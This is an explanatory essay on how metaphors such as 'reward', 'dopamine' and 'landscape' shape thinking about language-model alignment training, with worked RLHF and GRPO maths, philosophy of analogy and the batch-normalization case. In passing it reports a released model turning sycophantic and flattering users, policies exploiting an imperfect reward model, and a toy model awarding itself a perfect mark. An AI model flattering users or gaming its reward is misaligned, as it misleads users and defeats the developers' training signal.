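# How scientific metaphors guide and mislead thinking about AI alignment training

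## How models are aligned, and which sciences the vocabulary comes from

Alignment training is the further training that developers give a pretrained language model so that it behaves as they intend, which includes following instructions, declining some requests and calculating correctly. The training consists of arithmetic on a very long list of numbers. People explaining this arithmetic, to the public or to one another, tend to borrow words from older sciences. "Energy", "temperature" and "landscape" come from physics, "reward" from psychology, and "inoculation" and "selection" from medicine and biology.

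Readers who follow AI alignment will eventually see a model's reward compared to a hit of dopamine. Similar descriptions are easy to find. The website of a hobby project, *AI Dopamine*, calls human preference data "basically dopamine for the AI". *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs* (Crair, 2025), a magazine history of the field, describes programmers who collect people's ratings and give them back to the program "as goals to pursue". Harvard's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models* introduces the method with the example of a rat that gets a treat for pressing a lever.

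The statement that a model is "rewarded" for an answer can be read in at least three ways. It may mean only that training assigns a number to each answer. It may also mean that the model receives that number, as a rat receives a treat. The strongest reading is that the model likes getting the number and will work for more. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the last, and going through the training procedure step by step helps show which claims are justified.

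### Weights, sampling and pretraining

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until it draws a token that marks the end. This process is called sampling. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy when they view it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

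A model's weights start out random, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and pretraining adjusts them using large collections of text. At each position in the text, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of nine tenths gives about 0.11. The program then changes only the weights, using gradient descent. It works out, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight went up a little (the full list of these rates is the gradient), moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch of text.

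This yields a base model. It has absorbed a lot, but according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning, it "can do almost nothing with it on command". Given a question, it may well continue with five more questions, since many documents look like that.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Developers therefore assemble prompts paired with good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a rare plain account of how a company updates a deployed model, mentions "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". The program computes the same loss as in pretraining and adjusts the same weights, but it counts only the tokens of the answer.

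*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this difference as a multiplier on each token's loss. In pretraining, the multiplier is 1 for every token. In supervised fine-tuning, it is 1 for the answer's tokens and 0 for the prompt's. The reward will later enter the loss through this multiplier.

### A reward model fitted to preference pairs

Nobody can write down the ideal answer for much of what people want from an assistant, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Annotators therefore compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as a separate network that learns to predict human preferences. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer as input and outputs a single number.

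The usual way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a gap between two scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be picked. If the scores differ by 2, people should pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that it assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The language model's weights do not change during this step, so the preference data that *AI Dopamine* compares to dopamine trains a different network from the one that answers users.

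The resulting score is a rough estimate. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that the formula assumes consistent preferences (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) and that real people break this rule. Nor do people agree with each other all that often. In OpenAI's 2022 study of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, two hired raters made the same choice about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted people's choices about seven times in ten, according to Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*

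### The reinforcement learning update

Reinforcement learning differs from the earlier steps in that the model generates its own training text. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, boil the many published algorithms down to one loop. Take a prompt, sample several answers from the current model, have a grader (a person, a program or another model) evaluate them, and fine-tune on the result. The update, known as a policy gradient, is

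$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{M}\Big(Z_1\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x) + \dots + Z_M\,\nabla \log \pi(y_M \mid x)\Big)$$

Here Δθ is the change in the weights θ, *x* is the prompt, *y*ᵢ is one of the *M* sampled answers, and π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model gives that answer. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient of the log-probability makes the answer more likely, and supervised fine-tuning uses the same gradient. The advantage *Z*ᵢ is a single number per answer that sets how far to move the weights in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative. The step size η scales the whole update.

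In words: make each sampled answer more or less likely, in proportion to how well it did. The reward enters only through *Z*.

One popular algorithm, GRPO, computes an answer's *Z* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model produces four answers to an arithmetic problem and one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets a *Z* of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If the model is a toy policy with a single weight and a 25% chance of answering correctly, one update with a step size of 0.5 raises that chance to about 29%.

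If all four answers are right, every reward equals the average, every *Z* is zero, and the reward term doesn't change the weights. Adding 10 to all the rewards in a group would make no difference either, because *Z* depends only on how an answer's reward compares with the others in its group.

Davis and Recht remark that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained wrote the examples. They show that with right-or-wrong rewards, the well-known variants all increase the probability of a correct answer, or some increasing function of it. Song and colleagues used this similarity to build a system that trains on ordinary text, demonstrations and graded answers with one loss, changing only the multipliers. If 4 of 16 sampled answers are correct, each correct one gets a multiplier of 4 and the rest get 0. On reasoning puzzles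 with a small model of 124 million weights, mixing the sources reached higher accuracy than the usual sequence of stages for the same total computation. The result is small-scale, but it shows that the common form has practical consequences.

The formula sums only over answers the model samples, so if the model cannot produce a good answer and no engineer supplies one, the procedure has no good answer to strengthen. *What Broke & Why* uses another metaphor to describe this limit, calling reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source".

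### The KL penalty

When the grader is a reward model fitted to human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its weak point is that the reward model only estimates what people prefer. If training optimizes this imperfect score hard enough, the model will drift toward answers that score well but that people would not like.

Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model, and penalize the current model for moving away from it. For each sampled answer, the program divides the answer's probability under the current model by its probability under the reference model, takes the logarithm, multiplies it by a constant β, and subtracts the result from the reward. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3β. If it has become less likely, the reward rises slightly. The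 average log-ratio over the model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is why the deduction is called a "KL penalty".

Raheja and Pochhi say the penalty keeps answers varied and limits exploitation of the reward model. Without it, the best policy under the objective would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The penalty instead gives the best policy a simple closed form familiar from physics.

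*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that companies rarely run the three stages shown in textbook diagrams just once; they keep revising the preference data, prompts and reward models. They also adjust the reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses a public reward model for open-ended writing, where no program can check quality, and lowers the score of overlong answers when that score is positive. Some teams use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model's weights directly from the comparison pairs, so they don't need a reward model to score answers during training.

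A poor choice of reward can make a released model behave badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release. In the formula, changing the mix of signals changed which answers had a positive *Z*.

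### Reinforcement learning on checked tasks

Developers can often do without a model of human taste for mathematics and programming. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. The update is the same either way. *What Broke & Why* reports that work on reasoning and on agents often skips preference tuning and goes straight from an instruction-tuned model to this kind of training. Its game-playing predecessor is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google DeepMind built in 2017. Crair recounts that its reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

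### Where the reward goes

While the model is generating an answer, its input consists of the prompt and the tokens so far. The grader has not yet scored the answer. After it does, the training program converts the score into an advantage and uses that to scale a change in the weights. The next time the model runs, its weights are slightly different, but its input still doesn't include the score. The rat in the Harvard explainer sees and eats its treat, whereas in ordinary language-model training the reward is only used to calculate the weight update.

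Technical writing often suggests that the model itself receives the reward. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) states that the reward "is sent to the LLM as the reinforcement signal". Even Song and colleagues, whose loss function shows the reward as a multiplier, write at one point that the model "receives a reward". This idiom is older than language models. In the general framework of reinforcement learning theory, an environment passes a number to an agent after each action, and "the agent" includes the learning algorithm as well as the policy.

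There are exceptions, such as when a developer writes a score into the prompt or when a model runs tests during a programming task and reads the results as text. A stranger case is *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a self-described toy project in which a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, generated its own reward as text. After each answer, the training program asked the model what reward from 0 to 9 it would give and used that number as the answer's reward. In 30 of the 60 runs, the model also read in the question that it was undergoing training and could shape itself. The runs produced very different behavior, from claims of human-like feelings to one model announcing a perfect mark for its own work.

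So the model does not normally get reward the way a rat gets food. The formula alone does not show whether thousands of such updates can still produce a model that acts on beliefs about its grader.

### The borrowed terms

Some of this vocabulary comes from psychology. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons and rats by rewarding the behaviour he wanted, step by step, and held that consequences shape behaviour. By the 1970s, most psychologists had lost interest in such experiments. Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology before turning to computing, went back to them that decade. "I was mining the psychological literature for animals," he told Crair. He and Andrew Barto named their approach reinforcement learning, and Sutton describes it as "basically instrumental learning", the psychologists' term for learning from the consequences of one's actions.

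Other words came by other routes, and several have acquired more than one technical meaning along the way.

| Term | Source science | What it denotes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Physics | A score for an output, where lower means more probable; in preference training, the reward with its sign reversed |
| Temperature | Statistical physics | A number that divides the model's raw scores before sampling, so that higher values give more varied text; also the constant β in the KL penalty |
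| Partition function | Statistical physics | The sum that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 |
| Landscape | Physics, chemistry and evolutionary biology | The training loss viewed as height over the space of all possible weight settings |
| Elasticity | Mechanics | The tendency of a fine-tuned model to slip back toward its pretrained behaviour under further training |
| Reward | Behavioural psychology | The number that a grader assigns to an output and that the training program uses to compute the weight update |
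| Dopamine | Neuroscience | No fixed component: writers use it for the reward, for preference data, or for the gap between the reward received and the reward expected |
| Superposition | Quantum and wave physics | The storage of more features than a network has dimensions, as overlapping directions; also the range of characters a model could still play before sampling narrows it down |
| Collapse | Quantum physics for the sampling sense, everyday speech for the narrowing sense | The drawing of one output from many possible ones; also the concentration of probability on a few answers, as in "preference collapse" |
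| Inoculation | Immunology | Asking for an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows it less when nobody asks |
| Selection | Evolutionary biology and animal breeding | Making high-scoring outputs more probable, or keeping some answers or models and discarding the rest |

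## How an analogy supports a conclusion, and when it fails to

Calling a training signal a "reward", or the training loss a "landscape", gives people a short name for something unfamiliar. It also encourages them to expect that what they know about treats or hillsides will be true of the training method. Philosophers of science have long asked when such an expectation is justified. This is easiest to see in a case where physicists already know the answers.

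Teachers often tell beginners to think of electricity as water flowing through pipes, an analogy that *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science* (Gentner and Jeziorski, 1993) cites. A battery drives current through a wire as a pump drives water through a pipe. A resistor, which current passes through with difficulty, corresponds to a narrow stretch of pipe. Plumbing is the source, the familiar system that the analogy borrows from, and the circuit is the target, the system it helps to explain. The mapping is the set of pairings between the two, such as pump with battery and pipe with wire.

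### Hesse's two columns

The philosopher Mary Hesse, in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*, wrote analogies out as tables with one column for each system. Her simplest example, which Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces, compares the Earth with the Moon. Both are spherical, only the Earth has an atmosphere, and the open question is whether the Moon has people on it. For plumbing and circuits, a student's table might look like this:

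| | Plumbing (source) | Circuit (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy (known to be shared) | More pressure gives more flow | More voltage gives more current |
| Positive analogy | A narrower pipe carries less water | A thinner wire carries less current |
| Negative analogy (known to differ) | Water pours out of a cut pipe | Current stops when someone cuts the wire |
| Neutral analogy (not yet known either way) | At the same pressure, a pipe half as wide carries one-sixteenth of the water | ? |

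Hesse took the terms in the left-hand column from the economist John Maynard Keynes. She also distinguished two kinds of relation in the table. Horizontal relations run across a row and are the likenesses and differences between the two systems. Vertical relations run down a column and connect properties of the same system, usually as cause and effect. To argue from analogy is to propose that a vertical relation in the source (narrowness reduces flow, by a certain amount) also holds in the target.

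An argument from analogy can't be judged by counting the similarities between two domains. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same color as", among swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", among line segments. For example, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

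### Same equation, different cause

Ohm's law for a wire and Poiseuille's law for smooth flow through a pipe have the same mathematical form:

$$\Delta v = iR \qquad\qquad \Delta p = \dot{V}k$$

The voltage difference Δv equals the current *i* times a resistance *R*, and the pressure difference Δp equals the volume of water passing per second, V̇, times a constant *k*. Hesse called this kind of likeness, in which two systems fit the same mathematics, a formal analogy. A material analogy is a likeness in the properties or causes themselves. By this, Hesse had in mind likenesses people notice before they have any theory, such as the one between an echo and a reflection.

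The difference determines how to fill the empty cell in the table. Neither equation specifies what fixes the constant. In a pipe, the water touching the wall stands still and slows the water next to it, so the flow at a given pressure grows with the fourth power of the pipe's width. In a metal wire, electrons lose momentum throughout the metal, so the current at a given voltage grows with the cross-sectional area, and so with the square of the width. Halving the width therefore cuts the flow in a pipe to one-sixteenth but the current in a wire only to a quarter. A student who wrote "one-sixteenth" in the empty cell would be wrong by a factor of four, despite using a correct mapping and two correct laws.

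Hesse was wary of purely formal analogies. Mathieu's equation describes both an elliptical drumskin and an acrobat keeping his balance, but she called that analogy "useless for prediction" because the corresponding terms have nothing in common. She therefore set three conditions for a good argument from analogy. The systems must share observable likenesses, the relations between properties within each system (the "vertical" relations) must be causal, and the known differences must not include any essential property of the source.

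All three conditions look too strict. Mathematicians reason by analogy without appealing to causes, and physicists have applied methods from gravity to electrostatics with great success, although the link between the two is largely a shared equation. But the third condition does identify a real kind of failure. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid, and because a fluid neither appears nor vanishes, they concluded that heat is conserved too. By the mid-nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work. What counts as "essential" depends on the conclusion at stake, however, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. The cut pipe is irrelevant to calculating a current but matters a good deal to someone who worries that electricity is leaking out of an empty socket.

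### What people carry over

Hesse asked what makes an argument from analogy good, while the psychologist Dedre Gentner asked how people use analogies. Her theory, first published in 1983, is known as structure mapping. It holds that people tend to carry over relations between things rather than the attributes of single things. People who hear the plumbing comparison, for example, don't expect a wire to be wet. People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system. When the atom is compared with the solar system, they carry over "more massive than" from the sun and planet to the nucleus and electron, because mass helps determine which body circles which. "Hotter than" is also a relation, but they leave it out because it plays no part in the orbit.

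Once people have lined up the two systems, they use what they know about the source to fill gaps in the target. They carry over only what is connected to the shared structure. The result is a candidate inference, a claim about the target that the mapping suggests but does not establish. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, give the example of comparing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to water in a bathtub. People readily infer that the carbon dioxide level will fall only if removal exceeds emissions. They do not infer that bubble bath would improve the atmosphere, because bubble bath has no connection to the balance of inflow and outflow.

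Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, tested whether people who talk about electricity as "flowing" also think about it that way or only use the vocabulary. They gave people problems that nobody could answer from the words alone, such as how the current in a simple circuit changes when someone adds a second battery or resistor, either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

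Water is a good analogy for batteries. Stacking one reservoir on another doubles the height of the water and so doubles the pressure, while placing two side by side leaves both unchanged. Battery voltage behaves the same way. Another common analogy, a crowd pushing through gates, suits resistors better, because two gates in a row slow everybody down, but two gates side by side let twice as many people through.

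In the first experiment, the researchers gave the problems to 36 students with little physics and then asked how they had pictured electricity. The seven who had consistently pictured flowing fluid, and who understood how water behaves, did better on batteries than on resistors. The eight who had consistently pictured moving objects did better on resistors. In the second experiment, 18 students first learned one of the pictures. Of the answers from those taught the crowd picture, 93% correctly put the current through two parallel resistors at least as high as through one (it doubles), compared with 63% from those taught a water picture. These groups are tiny, and most of the students in the first experiment did not stick to one picture. Still, students made errors where their pictures would lead us to expect them, which is hard to explain if the pictures were only a way of talking.

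The prediction about batteries failed in the second experiment because students misunderstood reservoirs. Those who had learned the reservoir picture did no better on parallel batteries than the others, and when the researchers asked them about actual reservoirs, they got only about a third of the questions on flow right. In later interviews, many people thought that a stream of water weakens as it travels round a system of pipes, and they thought the same about electric current. The plumbing analogy is also correct for parallel resistors, since two narrow pipes side by side carry more water than one. Students who reasoned "two obstacles, so less flow" had misunderstood water. An analogy can therefore mislead even when the two systems match, if the audience has a wrong idea of the source, which is more likely with quantum mechanics than with bathtubs.

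How easily a comparison comes to mind is a poor guide to its quality. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes a study in which people had to argue persuasively about a situation that matched the plot of a popular film they had seen. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it shared only the underlying structure.

An extensive structural match between two cases doesn't make a conclusion likely. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars does, because ancient Mars was warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars is the better candidate, even though a score based on matching structure would favor present-day Mars.

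### Bartha's two requirements and Norton's objection

In his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Paul Bartha shifts attention from the likenesses between systems to the vertical relation, the connection between features within a system, on which the argument depends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sets two requirements. The first, prior association, is a clear connection within the source between the known similarities and the further property that the argument projects onto the target. The second, potential for generalization, is that there is no known reason why the same kind of connection could not hold in the target.

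Applying the requirements means explaining why the relation holds in the source, then checking whether each part of that explanation also holds in the target. At a junction of pipes, the water flowing in equals the water flowing out, only because water does not appear or disappear. Electric charge does not appear or disappear either, so the rule carries over to junctions of wires. The one-sixteenth rule, that halving a pipe's diameter cuts the flow to one-sixteenth, depends on a layer of still water at the wall of the pipe. Current in an ordinary wire has no such layer, so the inference fails. Both inferences rest on the same list of similarities, so "Is electricity like water?" is too coarse a question to have a useful answer.

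The second requirement refers only to *known* reasons. Someone who had never studied metals could not have ruled out the one-sixteenth rule, so it would have been reasonable for them to test it. A conclusion that meets both requirements is worth investigating but may still be false.

John Norton, in the chapter *Analogy* of *The Material Theory of Induction*, thinks it is a mistake to search for general requirements for analogical inference. The simplest schema (two things share some properties, so they share another) permits many bad inferences. Philosophers have responded with more elaborate schemas, but in his view each still depends on unguided judgment at the crucial moment. He argues that an inference is justified by a particular fact about the target, which he calls the fact of analogy and which people have to establish by investigation.

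His best example is Galileo, who saw points of light appear ahead of the advancing edge of daylight on the Moon and concluded that they were mountain peaks catching the sun. The comparison with mountains on Earth made this easy to explain, but Galileo could equally have used a head turning in a lantern-lit room, where the tip of the nose lights up first. The conclusion rests on the claim that the patterns on the Moon are shadows cast by sunlight traveling in straight lines. Given good grounds for that claim, the comparison with Earth adds nothing to the argument. Similarly, an engineer who has measured how current varies with voltage in a wire no longer needs the comparison with water.

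The usual reply is that Norton's advice is least helpful when investigators don't yet know whether there is a common fact, which is often why they need an analogy. If they already know the fact, they can use it directly. It seems sensible to use Bartha's requirements to choose which inferences are worth testing, but the test itself has to be the kind Norton describes.

### Metaphors that come before the theory

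So far both columns of the table have had clear entries, but in a young field they may not. The philosopher Max Black argued in 1962 that a metaphor usually does more than compare two things. On his interaction view, it applies to its subject a system of "associated implications", usually drawn from the commonplaces that people accept about the other thing. He rejected the comparison view, which requires speaker and listener to have the same definite likeness in mind. Boyd (1993), in *Metaphor and theory change*, sums up the difference by calling metaphors more open-ended than the comparison view allows. Hesse used Black's view to explain how theoretical terms in science get their meaning.

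Boyd also claimed that some metaphors help constitute a theory. As Sørensen, Thellefsen and Dewi (2021) summarize his idea, these metaphors express explanatory claims that nobody can yet state literally, and they can fix what a word refers to before anyone can define it. For example, Benjamin Franklin wrote of the "electrical fluid" in 1749, when he had no more literal description. Physicists now define current as the charge passing a point each second, so the word no longer depends on a comparison with rivers.

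A term of this kind may refer to nothing. Waves in water and sound both need a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light needed one too and called it the ether. Cummiskey (2010), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, draws on Boyd to deal with such cases. He argues that both causal contact with a thing and a description of it are needed to settle what a theoretical term refers to.

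The philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes one group that celebrates metaphor in science, in which she places Hesse, and another that dismisses it as a kind of superstition. She places Zenon Pylyshyn, who replied to Boyd in *Metaphorical imprecision and the “top-down” research strategy* (2012), in the second group. Imprecision is a serious fault if it prevents testing. When people do not agree on what a term refers to, no measurement can count against the claims they make with it, because a defender can always say that the term meant something else. "Dopamine" has no fixed meaning in writing about language models, so claims that use it have this problem.

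Boyd's defenders can answer that every science has to start somewhere, and that vague terms do no harm while researchers are making them precise. That seems right for a research program, but it doesn't rescue an individual argument. Bartha distinguishes guiding research, which a metaphor can do for years while its meaning shifts, from supporting a conclusion by analogy, which requires terms to mean the same thing from premise to conclusion. Franklin's fluid met this standard when it mattered, because he tied it to something he could observe.

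### Suggesting, explaining and serving as evidence

Franklin wanted to know whether pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electrical fluid of the laboratory, including its color, its crooked path, its passage through metals and the noise it made. Points attracted the fluid, so he reasoned that they would probably attract lightning too, and then wrote, "Let the experiment be made." He used the analogy to suggest a hypothesis, which is the least demanding use of an analogy. The hypothesis only has to be worth testing, because the test provides the evidence for or against it.

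An analogy can usefully guide research and still be badly wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the colors of light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating instrument. Quantum theory later explained those colors quite differently, but the search was still useful because the failure to find the expected patterns helped show that the colors had another explanation. The result is worse when an analogy becomes so entrenched that people collect only data that fit it.

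For an analogy to explain a known result, the relation it borrows has to hold in the target, at least for that result. Norton discusses an example from the 1930s, when physicists pictured the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, held together by something like surface tension while the electric repulsion between its protons pushed it apart. With *Z* protons and *A* particles in all, the model implies that a nucleus is stable only if *Z*²/*A* stays below about 42. For the common form of uranium the figure is about 35.5, near enough to the limit to explain why uranium splits so readily. The same model also predicts the gaps between a nucleus's energy levels when it absorbs energy without splitting, but the predicted gaps were much too large. The model's success with fission was no indication of this failure, which the physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf discovered by comparing the predictions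 with measurements.

The most demanding use is as evidence, where the analogy is supposed to make a claim about the target more credible than it was before. Probability theory makes the difficulty plain. An observation *E* supports a hypothesis *H*, given background knowledge *K*, if

$$P(H \mid E, K) > P(H \mid K)$$

But the similarities in an analogy are usually common knowledge already. They belong to *K*, so adding them again as *E* leaves the probability of *H* unchanged. An analogy can reasonably influence how probable *H* seems at the outset, or whether anyone takes it seriously, but it cannot then count again as new evidence.

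New measurements on the source can support a conclusion about the target if there are independent grounds for thinking that both systems obey the same law. Engineers can predict certain stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. They also measure how much pressure a fluid in a tube loses to friction and use it to estimate how fast the fluid gives up heat, which is harder to measure. The rule they use, known as the Reynolds analogy, sets one-eighth of the friction factor equal to a number that measures heat transfer. Experiments have shown that the rule is roughly accurate for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

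An argument from analogy is much weaker when nobody can check the target. Some philosophers hold that laboratory systems obeying the equations physicists use for black holes could provide evidence that real black holes emit radiation. Critics reply that nobody knows whether those equations describe real black holes. People who cite human evolution as evidence about what AI training will produce disagree in a similar way.

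An analogy that succeeds in one of these uses may still fail in another, because each use has a different standard. An analogy can suggest a correct hypothesis by luck, in which case the reason to believe the hypothesis is the test it passed. It can explain a result that someone has already measured if the borrowed relation fits that result, but the fit doesn't show whether the relation holds elsewhere. Plumbing might well suggest to a student that thin wires carry less current, and it might help a teacher explain why, but neither would be a reason to believe the one-sixteenth rule.

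### Four questions for any borrowed term

The following questions apply to any loan from another science, with the thin wire as a worked answer.

1. What maps to what? Pressure maps to voltage, water flow to current, and the width of the pipe to the width of the wire. If two people would fill in the pairs differently, they are using two analogies under one name.

2. Which relation carries the inference? Here it is the fourth-power rule connecting a pipe's width to its flow. The looser rule that narrower means less would support only a looser conclusion.

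3. What is known to differ? A layer of still water lines the pipe, and the fourth-power rule depends on it. The wire has no counterpart. Wires are also dry, which makes no difference to the current.

4. What observation would tell the two apart? Replace the wire with one half as wide, keep the length, metal, temperature and voltage the same, and measure the current. If the wire behaves like the pipe, the current will fall to one-sixteenth of its former value. It falls to a quarter.

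## Earlier machine learning cases in which a name stood in for an explanation

AI researchers were arguing about borrowed names long before language models. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, objected to colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "understand" and "goal". In ordinary programming, a label like "sort" helps the next reader because the programmer who chose it knows what sorting is and could write the routine several ways. But nobody in 1976 knew how to make a program understand a sentence, so a researcher who called his main loop "understand" was, in McDermott's words, "merely begging the question".

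McDermott's remedy was to rename the loop G0034 and see whether its programmer could still convince anyone that G0034 did some part of understanding. A name that describes what the code does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, would also work. He also called one of the terms in Conniver, a programming language he had helped design, "dumb". Relabeling tests whether an argument depends on what people already believe about understanding. If the argument no longer convinces them, it probably rested on a candidate inference that nobody had checked.

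Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, found the same habit in modern papers. They used "suggestive definitions" to describe technical terms whose everyday meaning brings in connotations that nobody has argued for. One of their examples is "reading comprehension", which in machine learning means answering questions about passages of text. In one set of questions built from news stories, a single sentence was enough to answer 73%, and only 2% required more than one. A program could do well on that set without comprehending much. Once a term like this has a technical meaning, later authors will confuse some readers whether they keep it or replace it.

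Lipton and Steinhardt did not want to ban such language. They praised the paper that introduced dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, because it confined a long comparison with sexual reproduction to a section headed "Motivation". They suggested authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or get a system working.

In 2024 the alignment researcher Alex Turner applied McDermott's complaint to his own field. His list of terms that distort thinking includes "agent", "power-seeking", "optimization pressure", "hallucination", and even "training" and "learning". It also includes "reward", which he argues implies something that the model finds attractive. Turner concedes that some of the terms are useful and that researchers need some of them to communicate, so he recommends using his substitutes at least in private thought.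 For example, he replaces "optimal" with "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations". But "equilibrated" also comes from the physical sciences, and it suggests that training has settled into a balance, although developers often stop a run when the budget runs out. Turner gives reasons to be suspicious of these words, but showing that a particular word led researchers to a false explanation takes an experiment. Researchers have run a good one for batch normalization.

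### Batch normalization and "internal covariate shift"

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, two researchers at Google, introduced batch normalization in 2015. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each unit in a layer outputs a number called its activation. For each unit, batch normalization takes the activations *y* across one batch of training examples (a mini-batch), subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learns:

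$$z = \gamma\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Networks with this extra step trained faster and tolerated larger weight updates, and within a few years most of the field was using it.

Ioffe and Szegedy explained the gain with a term from statistics, covariate shift, which occurs when a model receives inputs distributed differently from those it was trained on. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a network that is trained on crisp white digits on black and then given gray ones. A layer deep inside a network seems to have this problem constantly, because every update to the earlier layers changes its inputs. Ioffe and Szegedy called this "internal covariate shift" and proposed that normalization works by reducing it.

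Lipton and Steinhardt pointed out that the 2015 paper never specified how to measure the change in distribution, so its central claim was too vague to be true or false. They also noted that "covariate shift" had lost part of its meaning. In statistics, it means that the inputs change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. That condition generally fails inside a network, because after the earlier layers change, the same pattern of activations may come from a different picture and require a different answer.

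Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained three versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs: one without normalization, one with batch normalization, and one with noise added after batch normalization. The noise shifted and stretched every activation by random amounts drawn from a distribution that changed at every training step. If batch normalization helped by keeping inputs stable, the noise should have destroyed the benefit. Instead, the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalized one and much better than the plain one, although its activations were less stable than the plain network's.

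A defender of the original account could reply that each later normalization layer cancels some of the noise added before it. The plain network has no such protection, and the same noise stopped it from training altogether. The researchers' second measurement avoids this objection. They calculated the gradient for a layer's weights twice, before and after the earlier layers had taken their update, and defined internal covariate shift as the size of the difference:

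$$\text{shift}_i = \lVert G_i - G_i' \rVert$$

This captures the original intuition about a moving target rather well, since it measures how much a layer's update would have to change. Normalized networks often had more of this shift than plain ones. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear steps, the plain version had almost none, while in the normalized version the two gradients were almost uncorrelated.

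Their rival account is that normalization makes the loss landscape smoother. Gradient descent takes each step as if the slope will stay about the same along the way, so a smoother landscape permits longer steps. When they moved along the gradient and measured how much it changed, the plain and normalized networks differed by a factor of nearly a hundred, especially early in training. They also proved a bound on the steepness of the loss with respect to one unit's outputs in a mini-batch of *m* examples:

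$$\lVert\nabla \hat L\rVert^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\Big(\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf 1, \nabla L\rangle^2 - \tfrac{1}{m}\langle \nabla L, \hat y\rangle^2\Big)$$

The left side is the squared steepness with normalization, and the first term in the parentheses is the same quantity without it. **1** is a list of ones, and ŷ is the list of normalized activations. The two subtracted terms are squares, so they can only lower the bound, but the factor in front raises it when γ is larger than σ. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) therefore describes the smoothing effect as occurring in certain situations.

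The evidence against the old explanation is stronger than the evidence for the new one. Santurkar and colleagues varied the stability of the activations directly and found that it made little difference. They didn't vary smoothness on its own. Other normalization formulas they tried also smoothed the landscape and trained about equally well, despite larger shifts in distribution than in plain networks, but this shows only a correlation between smoothness and training performance.

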